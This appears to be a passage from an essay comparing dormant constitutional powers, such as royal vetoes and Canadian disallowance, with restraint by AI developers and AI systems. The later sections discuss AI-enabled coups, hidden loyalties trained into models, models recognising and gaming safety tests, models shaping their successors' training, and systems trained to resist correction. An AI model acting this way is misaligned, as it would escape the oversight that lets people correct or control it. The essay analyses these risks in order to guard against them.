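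Republicans object that one unelected person decides whether there is an emergency. Barber, in *What's The Point of Constitutional Monarchy?*, considers the idea of the monarch as a "long-stop", the cricket fielder who stops balls everyone else has missed. He argues that because the monarch judges when a situation is extreme enough to use the exceptional power, the power also affects ordinary politics. Ministers have to consider what the palace might regard as extreme.

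Barber also doubts that monarchs will be good at recognising and resolving constitutional crises. This takes skill, and someone who inherits the throne is only about as likely to have it as anyone else, or slightly more likely after an expensive education. Good advisers help, but the monarch has to choose them and understand their advice.

Even a monarch with fairly good judgement could be wrong more often than right when she refuses a bill. Suppose that over a long period, opponents sincerely believe that each of 21 bills would subvert democracy, but they are right about only one. If the monarch has a 90% chance of refusing the dangerous bill and a 10% chance of refusing each of the other twenty, she will on average refuse 0.9 bills rightly and 2 wrongly, so more than two-thirds of her refusals will be mistakes.

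A defender of the power can answer that the mistakes do not matter equally. Parliament can pass a wrongly refused bill after the next election, but if a bill abolishes elections, voters may never get a chance to undo it. With these numbers, the power is worth keeping if letting the dangerous bill through would be more than about 2.2 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, which seems easily true.

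The calculation assumes, however, that governments obey the monarch. A law-abiding government would accept even a mistaken refusal, while a prime minister prepared to abolish elections might ignore a correct one. If a refusal had only a one in ten chance of stopping such a prime minister, the dangerous bill would have to be about 22 times as bad. Many people would still accept that trade-off to protect democracy, but the argument now depends on whether soldiers, judges and officials would side with the monarch.

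A guardian of the constitution may also side with its attackers. In October 1922 Italy's prime minister, Luigi Facta, advised King Victor Emmanuel III to sign a decree of martial law against the Fascists marching on Rome. The King refused, Facta resigned, and the King helped to bring a dictator to power by inviting Benito Mussolini to form a government. By contrast, Spain's King Juan Carlos helped to defeat a military coup in 1981 by ordering commanders to uphold the constitution, but he relied on his authority over the army and did not need a veto.

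Barber thinks governors-general are in a better position than monarchs, because governments can choose them for relevant skills and being chosen this way gives them some indirect democratic legitimacy. But the prime minister who may later need restraining is often the one who chose the governor-general.

Courts can provide some of the protection that a dormant power is meant to offer. In 2001 the governor of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu appointed a chief minister, Jayalalithaa, whose criminal convictions had disqualified her from standing for the legislature. India's Supreme Court ended her appointment four months later, in a case that Twomey discusses. Judges are unelected too, but they hear both sides, decide together and publish their reasons. However, they may be too slow for a crisis that lasts a weekend.

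A more thorough republican remedy is to take the dangerous power to suspend or dissolve Parliament away from the prime minister as well as the monarch. If only a vote of the Commons could do either, nobody would need a monarch to refuse a prime minister's request.

### Dissolution in Britain from 2011 to 2022

Britain tried abolishing the power to dissolve Parliament. When the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats formed a coalition in 2010, the Liberal Democrats wanted assurance that the Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, would not call an election whenever it suited his own party. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 removed the Crown's power of dissolution and set elections five years apart. An earlier election required either the votes of two-thirds of all members of the Commons or a successful no-confidence motion after which no new government was formed.

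In 2017 Theresa May obtained an early election by 522 votes to 13. In 2019 Boris Johnson asked for one three times. He won each vote by a wide margin but fell well short of the required two-thirds, because most opposition members abstained. His government had lost its majority, yet it could not call an election and the opposition would not vote it out. Parliament ended the deadlock by passing a short Act that fixed the date of a single election. The Act needed only a simple majority, so the legal limit on early elections lasted only until most members wanted to bypass it.

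Both main parties promised to repeal the 2011 Act, and the Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022 revived the old power as if the earlier Act had never existed. The Lords wanted to require the Commons to approve each dissolution, but the Commons rejected this. The 2022 Act also bars courts from questioning how the power is used, a precaution after the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on prorogation.

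Less than four months after the power returned, there was alarm that Johnson might ask the Queen for an election instead of resigning. The Lascelles Principles, which had applied to nothing for a decade, became relevant again. Restoring the prime minister's ability to request an election had also restored the need for someone who could refuse. In 2024 Rishi Sunak requested one in ordinary circumstances, and Charles III agreed.

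A republican can still say that the power dominated no one between 2011 and 2022, because no one held it. But its return in 2022 showed that abolition lasts only as long as a majority supports it.

### Sweden, Luxembourg and Australia

Sweden removed its monarch's powers when there was no crisis. The last serious royal challenge to an elected government had been in 1914, when Gustaf V publicly attacked his ministers' defence policy and they resigned. At Torekov in 1971, the Social Democrats, whose programme called for a republic, agreed with three other parties to keep the monarchy but remove its powers. Under the constitution Parliament adopted in 1974, the king neither signs laws nor appoints ministers.

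The speaker of Parliament now proposes a prime minister, who takes office unless more than half of the members vote against. After the 2018 election this process took more than four months. Parliament rejected two candidates, including the sitting prime minister, Stefan Löfven, whom it later accepted. The speaker still had discretion over whom to propose and when, but the speaker was elected and acted in public, and Parliament could reject each choice.

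In December 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg told political leaders that his conscience would not let him approve a bill to legalise euthanasia. The prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, also opposed euthanasia, but he responded by proposing to remove the Grand Duke's right of approval and leave him only the duty to proclaim laws. Within days, parliament passed the constitutional amendment in a first vote, with no votes against. The amendment took effect in March 2009, and Henri then proclaimed the euthanasia law.

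This went further than the Belgian solution of 1990, which got round one refusal but left the king's power intact. It also depended on Henri's cooperation, because the old rules required him to approve the amendment that ended the need for his approval. The case therefore shows how to remove the veto from a ruler who objects to a bill but accepts that Parliament should prevail, not from one who wants to keep the veto. Barber suggests that in a crisis people might treat a law removing a monarch as valid even without the monarch's assent, but Luxembourg did not have to test this.

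Australia restricted the states' power to fill Senate vacancies after two states broke a convention in 1975. The convention, which had no legal force, was that a replacement should come from the same party as the departing senator. In a 1977 referendum, 73% of voters approved an amendment that made this rule part of the Constitution.

The new rule stopped states from giving a vacant seat to the other side, but it could not make them fill it. When a Labor senator from Tasmania resigned in 1987, the state's parliament did not appoint Labor's nominee, and the seat stayed empty until a general election that July. An empty seat can also change the result of a close vote, though it helps the other side less than a hostile replacement would.

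### Canada's disused veto over the provinces

Canada has kept two old powers over provincial laws. A lieutenant-governor can reserve a bill for the federal government to decide on, as Frank Bastedo did in Saskatchewan in 1961. The federal cabinet can also disallow, or annul, a provincial Act within a year of receiving it. Cabinets have done this 112 times, most recently in 1943 to an Alberta law against selling land to "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, a religious minority.

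The power's history gives some idea of how a government would use a veto kept as a safeguard. Federal governments mostly used it to defend federal authority and policy. Minorities sometimes benefited, but protecting them was rarely the stated ground. Ottawa disallowed several British Columbia laws against Asian immigration, and in 1937 it disallowed an Alberta law that stopped people from challenging the province's laws in court without its government's permission. But between 1882 and 1887 Sir John A. Macdonald's government also disallowed 13 Manitoba railway charters, largely to protect the Canadian Pacific Railway's monopoly. His government also disallowed, three times, an Ontario law letting others float logs past dams built by a prominent Conservative.

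The powers survived partly because politicians bargained with them. In the 1970s Pierre Trudeau offered to give them up in return for a bill of rights that would bind the provinces. In the 1981 negotiations the provinces obtained the "notwithstanding clause", which lets a legislature override certain rights for five years at a time, and Trudeau then kept disallowance. He had already declined to use it against Quebec's 1977 language law because he thought that would do more political harm than leaving the dispute to the courts. The Supreme Court said in 1981 that both powers were still legally available but had "to all intents and purposes, fallen into disuse".

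Recent provincial laws have led some people to call for the return of disallowance. In 2023 Saskatchewan used the notwithstanding clause to protect a rule that schools need parents' consent before using a pupil's chosen name or pronouns. Dalwood (2024), in *Original Powers*, made a legal case for disallowing laws of this kind. Alberta then used the clause for several laws, including restrictions on transgender young people. In *Letter to PM Carney*, McPherson (2025), an opposition member of Parliament from Alberta, urged the prime minister to use disallowance if necessary and described it as a safeguard that "remains fully in force". Baldwin, in *B.C. resident starts petition to enact Federal Disallowance Power*, reports on a petition with the same aim.

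Baldwin repeats Dalwood's argument that disallowance is democratically legitimate because an elected federal government holds it. This is a good answer to the objection to unelected guardians. But Macdonald's government, which used disallowance, was also elected, and because Albertans are a minority of federal voters, a cabinet that most of them voted against could annul a law that most of them wanted.

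The federal government had gone to court before McPherson wrote. In *Statement from Minister Fraser on Canada's Intervention before the Supreme Court* (2025), Fraser announced that as attorney general he had filed arguments about the notwithstanding clause. The case concerned a 2019 Quebec law that bans teachers, police officers and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work. CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (2026) reports that the court upheld most of the law on 27 November 2026. According to Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), four of the seven judges held that courts may declare that a law violates rights even when the clause protects it, although a different majority declined to make such a declaration in this case. A declaration would not annul the law, so someone who wants a protected law annulled still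 has a reason to ask for disallowance.

The legal scholar Richard Albert thinks the powers have lapsed politically, because officials have deliberately left them unused for decades and have publicly rejected them. Every cabinet since 1943 has behaved as he describes. But a convention depends on people who would object to a breach, and some of the people best placed to object are now asking for the powers to be used. A cabinet that wanted to use disallowance could do so by order, without passing a law, and it would have supporters.

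### What five countries can show

The changes differed in how hard they would be to undo.

| Country | Who decides now | What reversing the arrangement would take |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (dissolution) | The prime minister asks, and the monarch may perhaps refuse | An ordinary Act of Parliament, as in 2011 and 2022 |
| Sweden | The speaker proposes a prime minister and Parliament votes | Two votes in Parliament with an election between them |
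| Luxembourg | Parliament makes laws without the Grand Duke's approval | Two votes by two-thirds of Parliament, or one such vote and a referendum |
| Australia (Senate vacancies) | The state, which must choose from the same party | A referendum won nationally and in at least four of the six states |
| Canada (disallowance) | The federal cabinet | A cabinet order to resume using it; an amendment backed by most or all provinces to abolish it |

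Britain's abolition, made by an ordinary Act, was the only one reversed and also the easiest to reverse. A constitutional amendment is probably safer than an ordinary Act, but political support also differed. The British Act began as a bargain between two coalition partners, while the Swedish, Luxembourg and Australian changes had broad support across parties and might have lasted even as ordinary laws.

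These examples are also not a fair sample. They are well known because someone changed a power or called for its use, and countries where a dormant power caused no trouble attract less attention. These five countries can show what is possible, but not how often it happens. Sweden has run a monarchy for half a century without reserve powers, Britain brought back a power it had abolished, and Canadians have called for the use of a power that nobody had used for eighty years.

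They also cannot show that abolition is safe. By 2026 Sweden had gone about 51 years without a royal veto and Luxembourg about 17, and both were still democracies. Applying the formula used earlier for royal assent to those 68 years gives an upper limit of about 4% on the yearly chance of democratic collapse, which is too high to be reassuring. Britain has remained a democracy over the same period with its veto in place, so the comparison does not favour either side. None of the five has faced a government trying to end free elections since making its choice, and that is the emergency for which Jennings wanted to keep the veto.

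## Whether an AI holder's restraint could become a constraint

A company that runs a large social media platform could quietly change what millions of people read in the week before an election. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that such power dominates people whether or not anyone uses it, because they have no way to hold the company to account. He also describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browsing window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. The man changes his behavior because of what the algorithm might do, even though nobody has interfered with him.

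More capable AI would give its holders much larger unused powers. A company or government that controls such AI might be able to break into other people's computers, manipulate a legislature or take over a state. An AI system that ran an army or a power grid would hold power itself. Developers promise restraint, and some also train their systems to hold back. People exposed to these powers would be safer if the restraint did not depend only on the holder continuing to want it.

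### What supports a convention of non-use

Jennings's test covers precedents, the reason for a rule and whether the people concerned thought it bound them. A precedent is most useful if the holder wanted to use the power but did not, as with George IV in 1829. A reason helps only if other people share it, since they are the ones who will object to a breach. A holder who has accepted the rule in public also has more to explain after breaking it.

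The rule can still fail with all of this in place, as it did when Australia's Governor-General dismissed Prime Minister Gough Whitlam in 1975. Other people must be able to see a breach and then resist or replace the holder in time. They have more influence if the holder needs something they can refuse to give.

| Support | Monarch with a veto | Company or government that controls AI | AI system that itself holds power |
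|---|---|---|---|
| Precedents set under temptation | Few, such as 1829 and 1914 | A few costly pauses in 2026, over unsafe models | Many staged temptations in tests, few real ones |
| A reason that others share | Elected people should make the laws | Wide agreement against seizing power, much less on when to stop development | The developer supplies the reason in training |
| Acceptance by the holder | Mostly tacit | Public, but the holder can revise it | The system may express acceptance, but training also shaped what it says |
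| Breaches that others can see | Obvious at once | Often hidden inside the organisation | Visible only if someone checks what the system does |
| Others who can resist or replace the holder | Ministers and Parliament, without a settled procedure | Directors, staff, courts and regulators for a company; voters, courts and soldiers for a government | The developer, as long as it can retrain the system or switch it off |
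| The holder's need for cooperation | High | High now, but lower as AI does more of the work | Electricity, chips and repairs, which people still largely provide |

Companies also face competition when they hold back, while a king who signs every bill loses nothing to kings who veto some. A company that stops training a model may lose customers and researchers to one that carries on, so a rival's actions can remove its reason for restraint.

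Secrecy also weakens such a constraint, because people can't object to a breach they don't know about. A company can misuse a model internally, and a government can classify what it does.

### If AI does the work of officials and soldiers

The largest difference between a monarch and the controller of very capable AI is that the monarch needs other people more. A monarch can refuse a bill alone, but to stay on the throne afterwards she needs ministers who will govern, officials and soldiers who will obey them, and taxpayers who will fund the government. If George IV could have staffed a government with AI systems in 1829, Wellington's resignation would have worried him much less, though he would still have needed money from the Commons.

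Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed many people to help, or at least not to resist, and that those people can refuse. They argue that very capable AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that a government or army later adopts. A small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack far better than its opponents.

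A rough calculation shows what replacing people could do. Suppose a coup needs the help of 100 people, who decide independently and would each go along with a probability of 95%. The chance that all of them do is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Now suppose the leader replaces 90 of them with copies of one AI model. The copies have the same training and would probably respond in the same way, so they count as one decision. If there is a 50% chance that the model obeys, the chance that everyone cooperates is

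0.5 × 0.95^10 ≈ 30%.

To bring the figure back to 0.6%, the chance that the model obeys would have to fall to about 1%. Real coups can succeed despite some refusals, and real soldiers influence one another, so the original 100 people would offer less protection than the calculation implies. But it still shows that a model that often refuses may be a poor replacement for many people who each refuse occasionally.

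One objection is that a leader who replaces people with AI would still depend on the AI. A commenter on the version of the argument posted to the forum LessWrong points out that a plotter has to trust the AI to seize power on his behalf, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI has aims of its own, it may keep the power. This is a good reason for a plotter to hesitate, but it protects everyone else much less, because a reckless plotter may not hesitate, and the country would lose its government even if the AI disobeyed him.

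A stronger objection is that the AI must be able to do all of the work that matters. A system that writes excellent plans cannot guard a parliament building or repair a power line. A company would also depend on other firms' chips and on electricity that a government could cut off, and the police could enter its offices. It may stop needing researchers long before it stops needing people to do physical work. A head of government is better placed to carry out such a coup, because he already commands an army and can present automating it as ordinary modernisation.

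The argument also requires the plotters' AI to be much better than everyone else's. If the legislature, the courts and rival companies have AI that is nearly as good, they can use it to look for hidden loyalties and to resist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this, which is why they worry about exclusive access and recommend sharing capabilities more widely. Their claim is best understood as applying only to a holder who has a large lead and whose systems can do enough of the physical work. Such a holder would lose one of the main reasons to fear disobedience. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so we can't check how large the lead would have to be.

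Developers have started to plan for part of this change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets one threshold at the point where its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Researchers who threatened to resign after that point would have much less influence. For AI this capable, Anthropic recommends that developers limit the ability of every insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", to bypass the rules on how people may use the models. But this is one of its industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other developers won't.

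Disobedient AI is another possible replacement for disobedient officials. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, a document used to shape the models' values, Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power used to require many people's help. It asks Claude to refuse as those people might have done, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This would restore some of the protection that automation removes. In the calculation above, though, the refusal must be about 99% reliable to make up for 90 people, and it must survive any attempt by the company to train it away.

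### How developers' own limits have fared

Most of the limits developers have published are about models that escape control or help criminals, not about a company using an obedient model to gain power. They are still useful evidence because they show what happens when an AI holder's own promise becomes inconvenient.

Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in September 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, with stricter protections for more dangerous models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic also promised in the first policy to define level four by the time a model reached level three.

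In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level-three protections without having done everything it had promised for level four. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's main history of the policy did not highlight the change to this commitment, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that it had since defined the capabilities that would require level four. This is a fair defence against the charge that it broke the policy then in force, but it also means that the company had removed the obligation before having to meet it.

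Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member preferred a more flexible policy to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. The constraint was external because the sailors enforced it, but Anthropic's pledge had no outside enforcer. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as voluntary when it announced the revision.

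Anthropic gives a serious reason for the change. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. A promise to pause regardless of what others do may therefore make the world more dangerous. But Anthropic wanted to be released from its promise, and it also judged whether its own reason was good enough.

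The version in force since 8 July 2026, the ninth since 2023, retains a narrower promise. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. An advantage of this promise is that it covers the holder with the greatest opportunity to abuse its power. However, Anthropic decides whether it has a lead, and it has a commercial interest in deciding that a rival is catching up.

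The policy does set some real obstacles to changing it. The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, and it keeps the old versions on its website, most of them with the changes marked. Outsiders can notice Anthropic weakening its commitments more easily than they could notice a convention changing in Canada's Cabinet. But publication only alerts them to a change, and five versions in 2026 alone suggest that revising the policy is not very hard.

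Outside reviewers are another source of friction. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the use of a survey whose small sample and wording made it weak evidence about overall risk. A convention needs this sort of public disagreement, but the review did not oblige Anthropic to withdraw a model or stop work.

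### The promise to let evaluators in

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring independent evaluators into their companies with the same kind of access as employees. This could address hidden breaches, because an evaluator working inside the company may notice things that an outsider testing a finished model would miss.

Anthropic kept its promise at least in part. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic said it could demand narrow redactions but could not veto METR's findings, and METR could publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

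Other evaluators got less. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. That is sensible advice, because an evaluator who could lose a much larger contract is in a similar position to a governor-general who could lose his post, except that the evaluator has a reason to keep quiet altogether.

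OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms gave them much less access than an employee has. Apollo Research sent a team of six for four months, and METR was to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce had six weeks to study the company's tests and could not publicly disclose results for models that OpenAI used only internally. Goodfire was to study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of the four was to check whether OpenAI followed its safety commitments.

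These agreements are better than no access, and Apollo said that OpenAI could not ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. But Apollo could publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirmed the information or Apollo established it independently. If a company was hiding a serious breach, those employees might be the only people who knew where to look.

In October, OpenAI fired three employees for, in its words, violating policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them thought the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were justified. But if staff believe that talking to an evaluator could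 get them fired, the evaluator will find out less, whatever the contract allows.

### The White House accord and the pauses of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of directors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement created no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. That would make it much like a convention. But it is easy to call a rule binding on the day it is signed, before the signatories have had to obey it against their own interests.

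The accord also leaves much to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing. If two auditors use different standards, a company can choose the auditor with the easier standard, and people will disagree about whether the company has broken the rule.

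CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials followed up by meeting the signatories on 3 December and announcing deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to have a board committee meet by the January deadline to review compliance. The dates make the accord somewhat firmer because a missed date is easier to see than a vague failure to be careful, but missing one carries no stated penalty.

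| Limit | Who could loosen it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's remaining promise to delay | Its board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Criticism, since it must publish the change |
| Anthropic's access for METR | Anthropic | Suspicion, especially if METR complained in public |
| OpenAI's access for its four evaluators | OpenAI, by not renewing short engagements | Criticism from evaluators and former staff |
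| The White House accord | Each company, for itself | Perhaps the administration's displeasure, but no legal penalty |

Limits that a company negotiates with public officials are harder to revise than limits it sets itself. When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security matters. OpenAI can't remove that obligation just by publishing a new policy. But its directors still have to interpret the mission, so how much the obligation restrains them depends largely on whether the two attorneys general are willing to challenge them.

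Voluntary rules can also lead to laws. GovAI credits company frameworks like Anthropic's with providing a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The first pledges may therefore have done some lasting good, even though Anthropic later weakened its own. Similarly, Australia's convention on Senate vacancies became part of its Constitution after being broken.

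Restraint has also held in some cases, at least for a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model, built for very long tasks, that had misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended internal access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored access for a limited group. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

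These decisions have some value as precedents because OpenAI was competing hard and had much to lose from delay. They are better evidence than an untested promise. But OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules during the August pause, so it was deciding both whether to obey the rules and what they would be.

A more important limitation is that a company has selfish reasons to hold back a model it can't control. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions, and the company may be liable for any damage. A model that did exactly as it was told would most tempt a holder who wanted to seize power. None of the pauses shows how a company would behave with such a model and a large lead over its rivals.

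### Whether precedent passes to a retrained model

Suppose one version of an AI system has held power for years without abusing it, and its developer then replaces it with a newly trained version. When Charles III became king, the ministers, officials and public who had expected his mother to sign bills expected the same of him. People may likewise expect the new model to act as the old one did, and it may inherit its developer's written principles. But the developer may have changed its training data, its abilities and what it was rewarded for, and any of these changes could make it behave differently.

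One model's conduct proves little about the next model's. If a model has had a million comparable chances to abuse its power and has never done so, the formula for an unbroken record gives an upper limit of about 0.0003% on the chance of abuse each time. That limit applies only to the same model in similar circumstances. If each newly trained model counts as one trial and three have behaved well, the upper limit on the chance that a fourth will abuse its power is about 63%.

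This is too pessimistic if the models are closely related and the developer tests each one before release. Their similarity is evidence that a new model will also be restrained, as a common upbringing is for members of a royal family. Still, the evidence comes mainly from the training and the tests, and very little comes from the fact that earlier models behaved well. Precedent can carry over in a different way, if people have come to expect restraint and refuse to let a successor take power until someone has shown that it is also disposed to restraint.

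Models may also help shape their successors. Anthropic warns in its policy that systems widely used inside AI companies could manipulate both how later systems are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety. A monarch with similar influence would choose the heir's tutors and write the reports on the heir's progress. A well-disposed model might pass on its restraint this way, but a badly disposed one could pass on its defects and hide them.

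### A settled disposition or a lack of occasion

An AI system's restraint is easier to test than a monarch's. We can't know whether George V would have vetoed Home Rule in peacetime, but researchers can tell a model that it controls a company's servers and has an opportunity to keep that control, then repeat the scenario thousands of times with small variations.

The advantage depends on the model not knowing it is being tested. Suppose a model would abuse its power whenever it thought the opportunity was real, and mistakes one test in a hundred for reality. In 500 independent tests, the chance that it abuses its power at least once is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If it recognises every test, no number of tests will expose it. In its policy, Anthropic describes a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

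Tests can also leave out the conditions that matter. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that systems of several interacting models introduce many more sources of variation. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, had more time to persist with a task than existing tests had covered, and so more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

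Apollo's assessment at OpenAI is to examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against the company, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. Favourable answers to all four would be much better evidence than a clean record. If researchers also learned to identify a model's aims from its internal workings, as Goodfire hopes to help them do, they would depend less on waiting for it to misbehave. At present they can find some situations in which a model fails, but they cannot show that a model that has passed every test would refrain in a situation they did not think of.

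### Who can undo trained restraint

On Pettit's account, a good king's subjects are unfree because he might lose his virtue. The best argument that an AI system's trained restraint could be firmer than a monarch's is that the system need not have this weakness. A developer might train one so well that no argument, bribe or threat would get it to abuse its power. It would have no ambitious relatives and would not grow bored or frightened. The developer could test it far more thoroughly than anyone has tested a king, then give every copy the same restraint.

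Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram defend a related republican view in "Rule by Automation" (2022), which Hamilton discusses. They argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will of its own to impose, removes some of officials' discretion in applying the law, and is not affected by hunger, pride or a bad mood. The argument is stronger for a program that applies fixed rules to tax returns than for a system that pursues a goal over several days and decides how to reach it. Such a system makes choices that its developer did not foresee, and whether it counts as having a will may hardly matter for the people under its power.

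The developers' written principles add to the case. Anthropic's constitution absolutely prohibits its models from helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, bars them from pursuing goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources. It also forbids them to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. A model that followed this last rule would not act as a guardian of a country's constitution the way Kerr thought he should. Because the principles are public, people can point to a breach. They are also fuller than any written account of how a British monarch should behave.

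The reply is that whoever trains the system keeps the discretion. Trained restraint is external to an ordinary user, since the model will go on refusing however much the user wants its help, but for the developer it is closer to a revocable policy. If the people in charge change their minds, they can train another version or rewrite the principles, and the new system will follow their current wishes as reliably as the old one followed their earlier ones. On this view, the AI only serves the developer, so the question is what restrains the developer.

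Sparks and Jayaram accept a version of this point. They say citizens must have equal influence over a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans, so that the algorithm does not "simply transmit the will of its creators". Hamilton thinks today's technology companies fail this condition, partly because they operate across borders and change their products faster than governments can regulate them. His examples are advertising and social media, but both reasons apply at least as well to companies that develop very capable AI.

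A developer could try to give up its discretion by training a system to resist later changes. That would make the restraint external to the developer, but it would leave everyone subject to a system that nobody could correct. A small mistake in the system's idea of legitimate power might then become permanent. Anthropic rejects this course. Its constitution asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, and leaves the final decision in disputes about oversight to the company's official processes. This seems right for now, given how little anyone can prove about a model's disposition, but it leaves the discretion with the company.

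The reply therefore succeeds against the claim that training alone can do what a convention does. It would be weaker if retraining required the agreement of people who did not answer to the developer's leaders. Once its models can automate its research, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for training that departs from the public constitution. It also plans to publish its findings for an outside party to review. This would make secret retraining harder, though Anthropic would still own the records and run the AI that searches them.

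A firmer arrangement would give an outside body the power, perhaps by law, to block a change. This could not remove all dependence on other people's willingness to act, as *Domination and enforcement* argues about the state. But a developer who wanted to remove the restraint would then need the help of people who could refuse. Those people would have to decide for themselves, because an outside body that relied on the developer's model for advice on what to approve would add very little protection.
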